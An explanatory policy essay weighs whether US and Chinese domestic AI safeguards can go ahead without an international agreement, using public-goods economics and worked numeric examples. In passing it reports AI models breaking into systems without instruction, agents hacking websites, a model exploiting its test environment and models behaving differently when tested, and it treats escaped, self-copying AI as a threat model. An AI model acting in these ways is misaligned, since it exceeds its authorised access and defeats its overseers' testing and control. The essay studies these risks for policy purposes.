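# Whether domestic AI safeguards can be made independent of international agreement on AI risk

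## What it means for a safeguard to be independent

A domestic safeguard against AI risk is a measure that a state can adopt under its own authority to make harm from AI less likely or less damaging. Examples include testing rules for AI companies, export controls on chips, better-protected hospital networks and emergency plans for power grid failures. Governments disagree over whether to adopt such measures immediately and alone, or to tie them to what rival states agree to do. The disagreement matters most for the United States and China, which build the most advanced AI systems and compete for supremacy in the field.

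The practical question for an official is what the government should do at home now, while a rival is developing comparable AI and no binding agreement exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel (named contacts and procedures for one government to warn another of an AI incident), according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). No binding limit on AI development is in force between them.

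### Three kinds of dependence

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes that each country reduce AI risk for the sake of its own security, "regardless of what the other does". This makes each country's decision to act independent of the other's, but leaves open whether the resulting safeguard would protect anyone if the other country did nothing, and what a country would lose by going first. A safeguard can be independent in one of these respects and heavily dependent in another.

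Dependence of decision means that a state acts only if others do. For example, a law might require companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities, but be suspended until a rival country enacts the same requirement. Whether the law takes effect then depends on a foreign government, however useful the tests would be. A state might accept such a condition out of caution, or use it as a bargaining tactic, withholding a measure that would benefit its own people in the hope of getting something in return. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns against one such trade, in which China would offer more safety work in return for looser US controls on chip exports. He thinks safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail.

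Dependence of effect is about whether a safeguard still protects people when other countries don't act. For example, a country might ban its companies from publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a foreign company publishes an equivalent model a month later, people in the first country can download that one, so the ban has delayed their access by a month.

Dependence of cost means that a safeguard costs more when one country adopts it alone than when other countries adopt it too. If one government requires six months of testing before release, the tests can catch dangerous faults in that country's models whatever happens abroad. But foreign competitors release sooner and take customers from that country's companies. The same rule would cost each company less if all its competitors faced it.

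A measure's effects and burdens are facts, which a government can weigh well or badly when it decides whether to adopt the measure. In principle, it should compare the protection with the burdens, first assuming that no other country acts and then assuming that others do. If the measure is worthwhile even when the country acts alone, waiting for others gives up protection in the meantime, and the only possible gain is leverage in negotiation. The case for waiting is stronger when a measure is worthwhile only if other countries also act. Some measures become more valuable when other countries are careless. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computer network will need that ability more often if foreign developers are reckless than if they are cautious.

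Nobody can estimate those quantities with much precision, which gives governments a separate reason to hesitate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If a government postpones a testing rule because the tests are still poor, its decision does not depend on a rival such as China or the United States, even if its ministers cite that rival to justify the delay.

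### Where a safeguard can act

A state can intervene at several points between the making of an AI system and the damage it does. The earliest is the developer. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Because that level rises as the technology improves, a company can drop out of the group without its models becoming weaker. Safeguards at this point include testing models before release, protecting them against theft, and requiring developers to report accidents. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, and note that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary. They also report that testing before release has become harder to do reliably because models more often distinguish a test from real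 use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. That weakness would remain even if every foreign government behaved perfectly, which is a reason for a state not to rely solely on safeguards at the developer.

A state can also control who obtains AI models or the specialised chips that train and run them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres outside China. The United States did this on its own authority, although the data centres are in other countries. States can also restrict domestic use of foreign models or foreign access to their own. Quartz (2026) described the United States as exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access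 to China's most capable models.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model or change it, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. A developer that keeps a model on its own machines can block a user, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall parameters once they are public, so a state that wants to control access has to act before publication or accept partial control.

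Hardening makes likely targets, such as software, hospitals or power grids, more difficult to damage, whoever attacks. When a water company repairs a flaw in its control software, a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang or a malfunctioning AI system can no longer use that flaw, and the company does not need to know which of them would have attacked.

The last place a safeguard can act is in the response after harm has begun. The aim is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, keep essential services running and recover. Measures include backup power, spare hospital capacity, tested copies of data and a clear chain of command. These later defences protect hospitals and power stations within a state's own authority, whereas the earlier ones may need to reach a developer in another country, beyond its law. But hardening and response come too late to stop anyone from building the dangerous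 system, and some harms are too large or too quick to repair.

### Four routes of harm

The value of an agreement also depends on how the harm arises. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) separates AI failures that stay within a country from those that cross its borders. A self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco does local damage, which regulation and liability there can deal with. A model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks endangers people everywhere. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market. Systemic risks can build up without an accident or an attacker. For the other risks, combining the two divisions gives four routes to harm: an accident at home, an accident abroad whose effects cross the border, misuse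 by criminals or terrorists, and deliberate attack by a state.

The most serious kind of accident in any country is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. If a program misbehaves and an engineer switches it off a minute later, it has malfunctioned, but its operators have kept control. The danger of losing control has become more concrete with AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

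"AI incident" is a wider term that covers any event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. "Compromise" includes the theft of a model or tampering with it. "Threatens" includes near misses, which matter because a warning is of little use after the damage is done. Governments have not yet agreed on a definition. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in the same Straits Times article, asked whether the US–China text would count a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash as an incident.

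An agreement can help with accidents and with misuse by private groups because both governments stand to lose from them. It helps only modestly with accidents at home, since a state already has authority over its own developers, but the state may still learn from another country's tests. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. An agreement can help more with accidents abroad, because the country that suffers the effects has no authority over the developer and may not know what has happened, while the country where the accident began may know within hours. Each government can also have information the other lacks about terrorists and criminals who threaten both. Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published remarks warning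 that individuals or small groups could gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories, which would benefit neither country.

A deliberate attack by a state removes that common interest. The attacking government has the best information, but a truthful warning would spoil its operation. It can promise in advance not to attack, but the promise is only as reliable as the other side's ability to detect and punish a breach. Rivals have signed arms agreements under such conditions, so agreement is possible, but it takes more than goodwill and a telephone line. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, accordingly limits the proposed channel to shared risks such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state groups. It leaves clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state to other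 channels.

In practice the routes are hard to tell apart while an event is under way. An intrusion into a power company's network might come from an escaped agent, a gang or an intelligence service, and the first traces could look the same. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, found it unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents reached sensitive infrastructure in either country. A government that was attacking could give the same assurance. Communication can therefore make a state less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, provided the caller can offer some evidence, but it does much less to prevent a real attack. Private misuse and state attacks also overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that groups associated with states are among those using AI tools in cyber operations, and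 a government that shelters such a group has little reason to report on it.

### Limits and warnings

People use the word "agreement" for two different arrangements. A limit restricts what the parties may build or do, such as a ceiling on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on publishing models above a certain capability. To have force, it needs a definition of what is forbidden, a way to check compliance and some consequence for a breach. An arrangement for sharing warnings leaves each party free to build what it likes and requires only that it tell the other when something has gone wrong. This is a confidence-building measure, the diplomatic term for a limited step, such as notification or regular talks, that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without restricting their arms or technology.

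In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren model their proposed talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the two countries. They argue from precedent that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A treaty capping AI development would have to meet much more demanding conditions. In comments published by The Straits Times, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he also saw room for discussions to go ahead.

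Much of the confusion comes from official language. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) correctly reports that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. In November Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails" on AI. The phrase suggests limits, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or how they would apply. An understanding from the same trip, that humans must always take part in military decisions, would limit the use of AI but not its development. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

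Limits and warnings relieve different kinds of dependence. An early call describing how an escaped agent is breaking into networks can make a country's response considerably more effective, because engineers can fix the flaw before the agent arrives. A warning that a foreign company has published a dangerous open-weight model helps less, because it gives hospitals and laboratories some time to prepare but the model stays in circulation. A warning line does nothing for a company that is losing customers because its own government requires six months of testing. Its competitors would have to accept a similar delay, either under an agreed limit or because their own governments imposed one.

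## The argument for acting without waiting for other countries

The case for acting at once has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious harm from AI can start inside a country, or come from people whom no treaty binds.
2. An agreement between rival states takes a long time to reach, and it may fail.
3. Many defences are worth what they cost whatever other governments do.
4. A government should therefore not make those defences conditional on an agreement.

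The conclusion applies only to defences that satisfy the third premise. A government that accepts it can still negotiate with other countries, and can still decline to adopt alone a safeguard that works only if others adopt it too.

An accident involving two American companies in the summer of 2026 supports the first premise. According to the Office of Senator Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without any human instruction. Several days passed before anyone identified the model as responsible. No promise from Beijing about Chinese models could have prevented this. Senators responded to the accident in the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), insisting that the federal government "cannot be passive" as such capabilities emerge.

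Criminals and terrorists don't sign treaties. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the US and China would use talks to look for ways to keep advanced models away from non-state groups, Semafor reported. A treaty can oblige both governments to guard their companies' models and pursue such groups, but some groups will evade these measures.

Recent diplomacy supports the second premise. The United States and China agreed to start a government dialogue on AI after a summit in May 2026, but their September summit set no limit on what either country may build. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, gives a reason to expect little more. Some American developers fear that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can control. Chinese companies, which have less computing power and are progressing more slowly, think this is a long way off, and Chinese policymakers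 seem to agree. A government that expects no crisis soon has little reason to accept a slowdown, especially while its companies are trying to catch up.

American leaders are reluctant too. According to Enikos' *17 Δημοκρατικοί γερουσιαστές πιέζουν τον Τραμπ για συμφωνία-ορόσημο με τον Σι*, a Greek account of a Politico report, Trump used his September speech at the United Nations to reject a global body to govern AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and feared talks would lead to theft of intellectual property. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, called the international community "not very effective" in dealing with AI threats, according to Responsible Statecraft. An agreement may still be possible, but a government that waits for one can't know how long it will go without protection.

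### Who makes the argument

Under what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each government would make the most important decisions at home. He still wants the two countries to hold official talks, and unofficial ones on less sensitive subjects. They could use these to warn each other of new threats and compare ways of testing whether a model can discover a new pathogen or evade its operator's control.

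The talks would also give each side some idea of the other's precautions. If Chinese officials claim to be testing for a particular danger, the Americans need not believe them, but Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. He treats binding agreements as a bonus and concedes that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

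The proposal relies on each government seeing the danger for itself, and China's may not. Chan writes that Chinese policymakers worry mostly about political and social risks such as deepfakes of leaders, although cyberattacks have begun to get their attention. Self-interest won't lead a government to guard against a loss of control that it doesn't expect, which weakens Sheehan's hope that both countries will make progress side by side. The United States still has reason to act if its own government expects the danger.

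Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, argues for the same policy on competitive grounds in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He begins with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways, with little slack between them, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Companies are now adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems, including supply chains and power networks, so Jackson expects AI accidents to become a regular part of economic life. A country's net gain from AI is its benefits minus the cost of these accidents.

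Jackson compares the race to invent advanced AI to a sprint, and the years of using it to a marathon in which frequent accidents slow a runner down. In one example, the runner-up in the sprint has AI-related costs 5 percent lower than the winner's and eventually overtakes it. This small difference can decide the outcome because Jackson assumes in this example that costs are nearly as large as benefits. With benefits of 100 and costs of 95, for instance, cutting costs by 5 percent raises the net gain from 5 to 9.75. With costs of only 10, the same cut raises it from 90 to 90.5, and a head start would matter much more. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less if accidents are few and do little damage.

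For a government deciding whether to wait, Jackson's more useful claim is that resilience can "armor countries against AI mishaps that occur in competing nations". Most of the measures work even if no one knows who or what caused an incident. Jackson finds that neither the US AI Action Plan nor China's current five-year plan treats resilience as a source of national advantage, although both include measures against AI risk.

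Legislators from both American parties have taken similar positions. Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump on 23 September 2026, the day before his planned meeting with Xi. They said that talks with Beijing should not hold up stronger safeguards in the United States, according to a paraphrase of the letter in IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They also wanted an agreement with China, and asked Trump to seek common testing rules and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems.

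Jim Banks, a Republican senator, is much more suspicious of agreements. In a May 2026 letter, reproduced in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026), he calls the idea of an AI "grand bargain" with China naive. His test for what to discuss with Beijing is whether the United States should adopt a policy alone for its own security, even knowing that China may cheat. If it should, he says, then it is worth asking China to do the same.

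A rule requiring companies to report the theft of a model could pass this test, and Banks asked the administration to consider which incidents companies should have to report. In June he also urged it to include self-improving AI in any voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). A mutual pause would probably fail his test, because a country that paused while its rival secretly continued could lose its lead. The test is a good guide to what a country should do alone, but it would exclude from consideration the measures that most need an agreement.

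In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke makes this argument about American politics. She points out that China already has burdensome AI regulations and concludes that lawmakers in Washington can no longer use China as an excuse for inaction.

### A worked example

Hardening a country's systems against AI events can be worth the cost whatever a rival does, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose a serious AI event would cause a loss of 100, and the yearly probability of one starting at home is 0.06. Sources abroad add 0.10 to that probability if the rival is careless, or 0.04 if it cooperates on safety. The expected yearly loss is therefore 16 with a careless rival and 10 with a cooperative one. If hardening cuts the damage by 40 percent wherever the event starts, it saves 6.4 a year in the first case and 4 in the second, so it is worthwhile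 in both if it costs less than 4 a year.

| Expected yearly loss, before paying for hardening | Rival careless | Rival cooperates | Saved by cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hardening | 16.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| With hardening | 9.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Saved by hardening | 6.4 | 4.0 | |

If hardening costs 3 a year, the country benefits whether or not the rival cooperates, with a net gain of 3.4 a year when the rival is careless and 1.0 when it cooperates. A government that postpones hardening during three years of fruitless talks gives up 10.2. If hardening costs 5 a year, the country gains 1.4 a year when the rival is careless and loses 1.0 when it cooperates. For a government that has to decide before it knows whether the rival will cooperate, hardening is then the better choice if the probability of cooperation is below about 58 percent.

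Hardening is most valuable when agreement fails, because the country then suffers more of the events whose damage hardening can reduce. A government that waits for its rival to cooperate before hardening would have defences only if the rival cooperates, which is when it needs them least.

Hardening also makes an agreement less valuable, since each event the agreement prevents would have done less damage. The saving from cooperation falls from 6.0 to 3.6. That is more than hardening costs in the cheaper version of the example, so a well-defended country still has good reason to negotiate.

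### Objections to acting first

A government rarely loses negotiating leverage by hardening its own systems before reaching an international agreement. China gains almost nothing when American hospitals repair their networks, so it would offer almost nothing in return, and a threat to leave them unrepaired would mainly hurt Americans. Acting first could give up more leverage when the safeguard applies to AI developers. An American AI agent that escapes its operators' control could reach Chinese networks, so China benefits when American companies test their models well, and Washington could in principle ask for something in exchange.

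As he does on chip controls, Sheehan advises keeping safety out of such trades and walking away if Chinese officials want nothing else. Some American legislators also want to keep chips out of negotiations, for a different reason. Before a Trump–Xi meeting in October 2025, a group including the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Trump never to bargain with AI chips in trade talks, according to Senate Democrats.

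Sheehan may be too strict about bargaining in general, since governments sometimes do useful things for poor reasons. But in the cheaper version of the example, a government that holds back a worthwhile safeguard loses 3.4 for every year that the rival stays careless, and the eventual concession would have to be worth more than that loss. A government that acts first can still offer to share its testing methods or ask its rival to match what it has done.

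Another worry is that people who see defences going up may overestimate their protection and lose interest in a treaty. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* contrasts private shelters with the AI treaty that the article calls for Trump and Xi to conclude.

The worked example gives this worry some support. The expected loss is 10.0 with an agreement and no hardening, and 12.6 with hardening and no agreement, including the 3 spent on hardening. A country is therefore worse off if its defences prevent an agreement it would otherwise have reached. But even if hardening ruled out any agreement, it would still be the better choice unless the chance of an agreement without it was above about 57 percent. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

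It is also uncertain whether defences weaken the will to negotiate. The 17 senators wanted both stronger safeguards and a treaty, though one letter from politicians is weak evidence of how the public or a president would react. Officials can reduce this risk by stating plainly which harms their defences don't cover. Jackson does this when he warns readers that his case for resilience is not an argument against prevention.

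Rivals may also misread defensive work as preparation for an attack. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. One state's efforts to protect itself alarm another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. The director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University in Shanghai described such a spiral in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, in October 2026. In the director's account, American restrictions would lead China to strengthen its capacity for innovation and self-defence, and Washington might then interpret this as a "new threat" and impose more restrictions.

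The measures that the article criticises aim to exclude or slow down Chinese technology. One orders US federal agencies to remove software made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from their computers. China's Foreign Ministry objected to this domestic safeguard. Repairing a water system is much less likely to alarm anyone. Cases are harder when the same work serves both attack and defence. For example, a team that searches for software flaws can report them for repair or keep them for use against an enemy. Even purely protective measures can worry a rival if they are extensive enough, because a state that expects to withstand retaliation may be more willing to strike first.

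The United States can make its intentions clearer to China. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that the government repair flaws in open-source software on a large scale. The repairs would protect Chinese users too, and each published repair removes a flaw that an attacker could have used. They also think that how Washington describes its aims affects what Beijing does. If Chinese leaders believe that the United States wants AI in order to threaten the Communist Party's rule, they may cut corners on safety to catch up. Sheehan similarly argues that when a country keeps its precautions secret, a rival's leaders will assume the worst. Both points are reasons to explain defensive work to a rival, which the United States can do without postponing the work.

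Governments could also waste money by overestimating the threat. If the true probabilities were half those assumed in the example, hardening would save 3.2 a year with a careless rival and 2.0 with a cooperative one. At a cost of 3, it would barely pay for itself in the first case and lose money in the second.

Jackson replies that many of these protections have other uses. Better preparation for epidemics helps against natural diseases even if nobody ever uses AI to design a pathogen. If the other uses of hardening were worth 1 a year, it would produce a net gain with a careless rival and break even with a cooperative one, even at the halved probabilities. The argument is weaker for equipment that deals only with AI, such as controls that let a data centre shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the rest. A government has more reason to wait before buying that equipment,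 but it should wait for better evidence about the threat, which an international agreement would not provide.

Jackson adds that a company may gain little from its own precautions if the firms connected to it take none. This is an example of weakest-link protection, in which the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. The problem gives a government a reason to act within its own country, where it can legally require companies to take more care, but it is much harder to solve across borders.

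### Dangers that start abroad

The opposing view is strongest for harms that no country can do much about once they start. An engineered disease might spread faster than anyone could produce a vaccine. An AI system that escaped its operators might copy itself to computers around the world before anyone understood what it was doing. Such events would have to be stopped at their source, which could be a laboratory in another country.

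If hardening reduces the damage from an event of this kind by 5 percent instead of 40, it saves 0.8 a year with a careless rival and 0.5 with a cooperative one, far less than its cost of 3. Cooperation saves 6.0 without hardening and 5.7 with it. Controlling domestic developers would help, but a country that removed all the risk from its own companies would still face an expected loss of 10 from a careless rival. For these dangers, a government that spent its money and attention on defences at home would be neglecting the cooperation it needed.

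The danger from abroad also does not seem remote. Chan writes that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as those from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and are likely to pose many of the same risks. Thorbecke reports that Frontier Security, a US-based company, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had exploited a loophole in its isolated test environment. Brundage and Werner argue that export controls are not a lasting alternative to an agreement, because they have slowed China down but can only delay its development of very powerful AI.

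Acting alone might even increase the danger. If American companies stopped training more capable models and Chinese companies continued, the lead could pass to developers who took fewer precautions. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a country should hold back only when it can be reasonably sure that its rival faces limits too. Wagman so proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other. The 17 senators also wanted technical ways to check that both countries kept to any agreement, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Brundage and Werner expect such checks to rely on tracking the use of computing power.

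Neither Sheehan nor Jackson has a full answer to this. Sheehan says only that the two countries would need to adapt quickly if parallel efforts proved insufficient, and by then it might be too late to negotiate. Jackson sets aside the scenarios in which AI threatens human survival. Their arguments are convincing for harms that a country can reduce or absorb, but much weaker for the worst ones.

The opposing view is a strong reason to negotiate, but it doesn't justify delaying a defence that is already worth its cost. A treaty would take years to come into effect, and American developers would cause accidents in the meantime. Repairing a hospital's network during those years wouldn't weaken the treaty.

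There is real disagreement about acting alone when the proposed safeguard is a form of restraint, such as a pause in training more capable models. A country that pauses alone may reduce the risk from its own laboratories and still be no safer overall, while putting itself at a serious competitive disadvantage. In that case the third premise fails, and a government can reasonably make its decision depend on what its rival does, as long as it is actively seeking the agreement it says it needs.

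## Which safeguards depend on what other countries do

If only one country adopts a safeguard such as a pause in training, the safeguard's effect depends on how different countries' efforts combine. Economists have analysed this for public goods such as the ozone layer, which benefit everyone, including those who contribute nothing. Each country is tempted to free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the work to others, and no world government can tax it into contributing.

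### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that sometimes only the smallest contribution matters (the weakest-link case) and sometimes only the largest (the best-shot case). *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to his 1983 paper, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is member i's contribution and X is what the whole community gets.

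Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The strength of a wall may depend on the total work of its builders. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the laziest builder's section matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

Suppose two countries each make an effort of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, to prevent some harm, and a third makes an effort of 0.2.

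| Type | Formula | Protection at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 | If the third country moves from 0.2 to 0.3 | If one careful country moves from 0.9 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best shot | max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Summed | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The maximum sum is 3, so 2.0 is two-thirds of the possible protection. In the weakest-link case, a careful country gains nothing by doing more at home and would do better to help or pressure the careless country. In the best-shot case, it can ignore the careless country.

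Scott Barrett applied these types to relations between states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the disease survives if even one country fails to eliminate it. The polio vaccines were best-shot goods, because the whole world now uses vaccines that Americans developed for Americans. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up across countries, since a tonne has the same effect wherever it is emitted.

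A country that does less than everyone else on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection too, so it has little to gain by free-riding. With a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts, so every country but one has a reason to stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed these predictions. Rival governments may behave less predictably than the participants did.

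Free-riding on a best-shot good is often harmless. Barrett shows that one country will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. If a vaccine costs 40 and is worth 50 to the United States, the United States gains by paying for it alone. If the vaccine costs 60 and is also worth 20 to Europe, neither would pay for it alone, but they would gain a total of 10 by splitting the cost.

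The order in which countries act also matters. When two parties choose their efforts for a weakest-link good at the same time, they can get stuck doing little because each expects the other to do little. Varian finds that if one moves first and the other can see what it has done, they avoid this and reach the highest level that both are willing to match. A government that acts early and openly on a weakest-link safeguard may therefore lead others to do more, though not beyond the level they want for themselves. With summed efforts, moving one after the other never raises the total and can reduce it, because the first mover can do nothing and leave the work to the other.

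### When a careless neighbour makes precautions less worthwhile

The three formulas describe how much protection countries get, but a government also has to decide whether its own contribution is worth making. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied this decision using airlines that could screen baggage for bombs. Screening stopped bombs in bags that passengers checked in with the airline itself, but not in bags transferred from other airlines, which it had no time to examine.

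The same model can describe two countries deciding whether to impose safety controls on their AI developers. Controls cost c and remove the risk from a country's own developers. Without them, there is a probability p that those developers cause a catastrophe at home, with a loss of L. An uncontrolled neighbour passes on a catastrophe with probability q. If the country's income is Y, it can expect one of four payoffs:

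| | Neighbour invests in controls | Neighbour does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Country invests | Y − c | Y − c − qL |
| Country does not invest | Y − pL | Y − pL − (1 − p)qL |

The bottom right entry contains (1 − p)qL because the model counts only one catastrophe, so the neighbour's failure adds to the loss only if the country has not already caused the catastrophe itself.

If the neighbour invests, the country should invest when Y − c > Y − pL, or c < pL. If the neighbour does not invest, the country should invest when Y − c − qL > Y − pL − (1 − p)qL. Cancelling Y and qL leaves c < pL − pqL, or c < p(1 − q)L. The country should therefore be willing to spend less on the investment when its neighbour does not invest.

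Let p be 0.1, q be 0.3 and L be 100, and suppose controls cost 8. Controls reduce a country's expected loss by 10 if its neighbour has them and by 7 if it does not. If the neighbour has controls, the country invests, because 8 is less than the expected loss of 10 it would otherwise face. If the neighbour has none, the country does not invest, because its expected total would be 38 with controls (8 plus an expected loss of 30) and 37 without them. Each country therefore invests only if the other does, so they could both invest at a cost of 8 each, or both go without and face an expected loss of 37 each.

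The price of the controls determines what kind of cooperation the countries need:

- Below 7, each country gains by investing whatever the other does.
- Between 7 and 10, each wants to invest if it is confident that the other will. Kunreuther and Heal call this a coordination problem. Talks and credible evidence of each other's precautions might solve it, since neither side gains by cheating.
- Between 10 and 37, both would be better off if both invested, but each would do better still by leaving the expense to the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement needs some way to detect and punish cheating.
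- Above 37, the controls aren't worth having even if both countries adopt them.

Sheehan's proposal that each country work on safety in parallel suits controls that cost less than 10. It is much less promising for controls that cost between 10 and 37, which is the widest range.

The fall from 10 to 7 depends on the model's assumption that a second catastrophe does no further damage, so a country's own precautions are wasted whenever its neighbour would have caused the loss anyway. That is reasonable for an airliner, which can be destroyed only once, and perhaps for an AI system that takes permanent control of a country's infrastructure. But it doesn't hold for most AI incidents, since two hospital shutdowns do more harm than one. If losses add up in this way, controls are worth up to 10 whether or not the neighbour has them, so a country has no reason to give them up because its neighbour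 is careless.

For true one-off catastrophes, having more careless neighbours can reduce the value of a country's own controls. A virus on one computer can infect all the others on its network, whereas a transferred bomb can destroy only one plane, and an AI agent that copies itself would behave more like the virus. If each careless country independently had a 0.3 chance of passing on the catastrophe, controls would be worth up to 4.9 with two such neighbours and only 2.4 with four. Kunreuther and Heal find that the incentive to protect a computer on an unprotected network approaches zero as the network grows.

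AI companies may already be reasoning along these lines. Anthropic has noted that required safeguards can be lowered if another developer passes a capability threshold without them, according to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026). But fear of losing customers could explain this just as well.

Hardening works differently because it also limits harm from outside. The Israeli airline El Al was an exception in the baggage study because it screened bags transferred from other airlines as well as its own. Its screening was more useful when other airlines were careless. With the new numbers, hardening that cuts the loss by 40 percent, as in the earlier example, saves 4 when the neighbour is careful and 14.8 when the neighbour is careless. Controls on the country's own developers save 10 when the neighbour is careful and 7 when the neighbour is careless. So for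 a catastrophe that can happen only once, a reckless rival gives a government less reason to control its own developers and more reason to invest in hardening.

Barrett thinks governments will probably respond to the threat of bioterrorism by spending less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Each country receives only part of the benefit of preventing an attack and can't rely on others to prevent one. Spending this way may be the best choice for each country and still leave the world with too little prevention.

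### The main AI safeguards by type

These economists wrote about disease, defence and baggage, so applying their types to AI takes some judgement. The table adds a "local" type for safeguards whose effect depends mainly on the country that adopts them. "Model weights" are a model's trained parameters.

| Safeguard | Type | Reason | Is the type disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing the release of dangerous model weights | Weakest link | One developer's publication makes the model available everywhere | Yes: delaying a release may be useful even if another country allows one later |
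| Preventing loss of control | Weakest link if the system can spread across borders, otherwise local | One escaped system could harm every country | Yes: it depends on how far the harm spreads and whether a leading country could contain it |
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Best shot for finding a flaw and writing a repair, local for installing it | One published repair serves every user of the software | Yes: efforts add up if different teams find different flaws |
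| Vaccine and detection research | Best shot | One successful design can serve every country | No, though its chances of success are |
| Local hardening | Local | The defences protect the country's own hospitals, power grids and networks | No, except where countries share a network |
| Emergency response | Mostly local | A country's own services treat the injured and restore power | Partly: fast-spreading harm also calls for warnings from abroad |
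| Slowing development | Weakest link or summed | The least restrained developer may reach a dangerous capability first | Yes: it depends on whether the danger comes from the first such system or from total activity |

**Model release.** One country's ban on publishing model weights can have some value even if another country permits publication, because it can delay release. The weakest-link formula is too pessimistic if it treats such a ban as worthless. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) studies "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. It finds that countries can sustain arrangements for supplying these goods that leave them better off, without outside enforcement. How well a release ban fits this description depends on how soon foreign developers publish an equivalent model.

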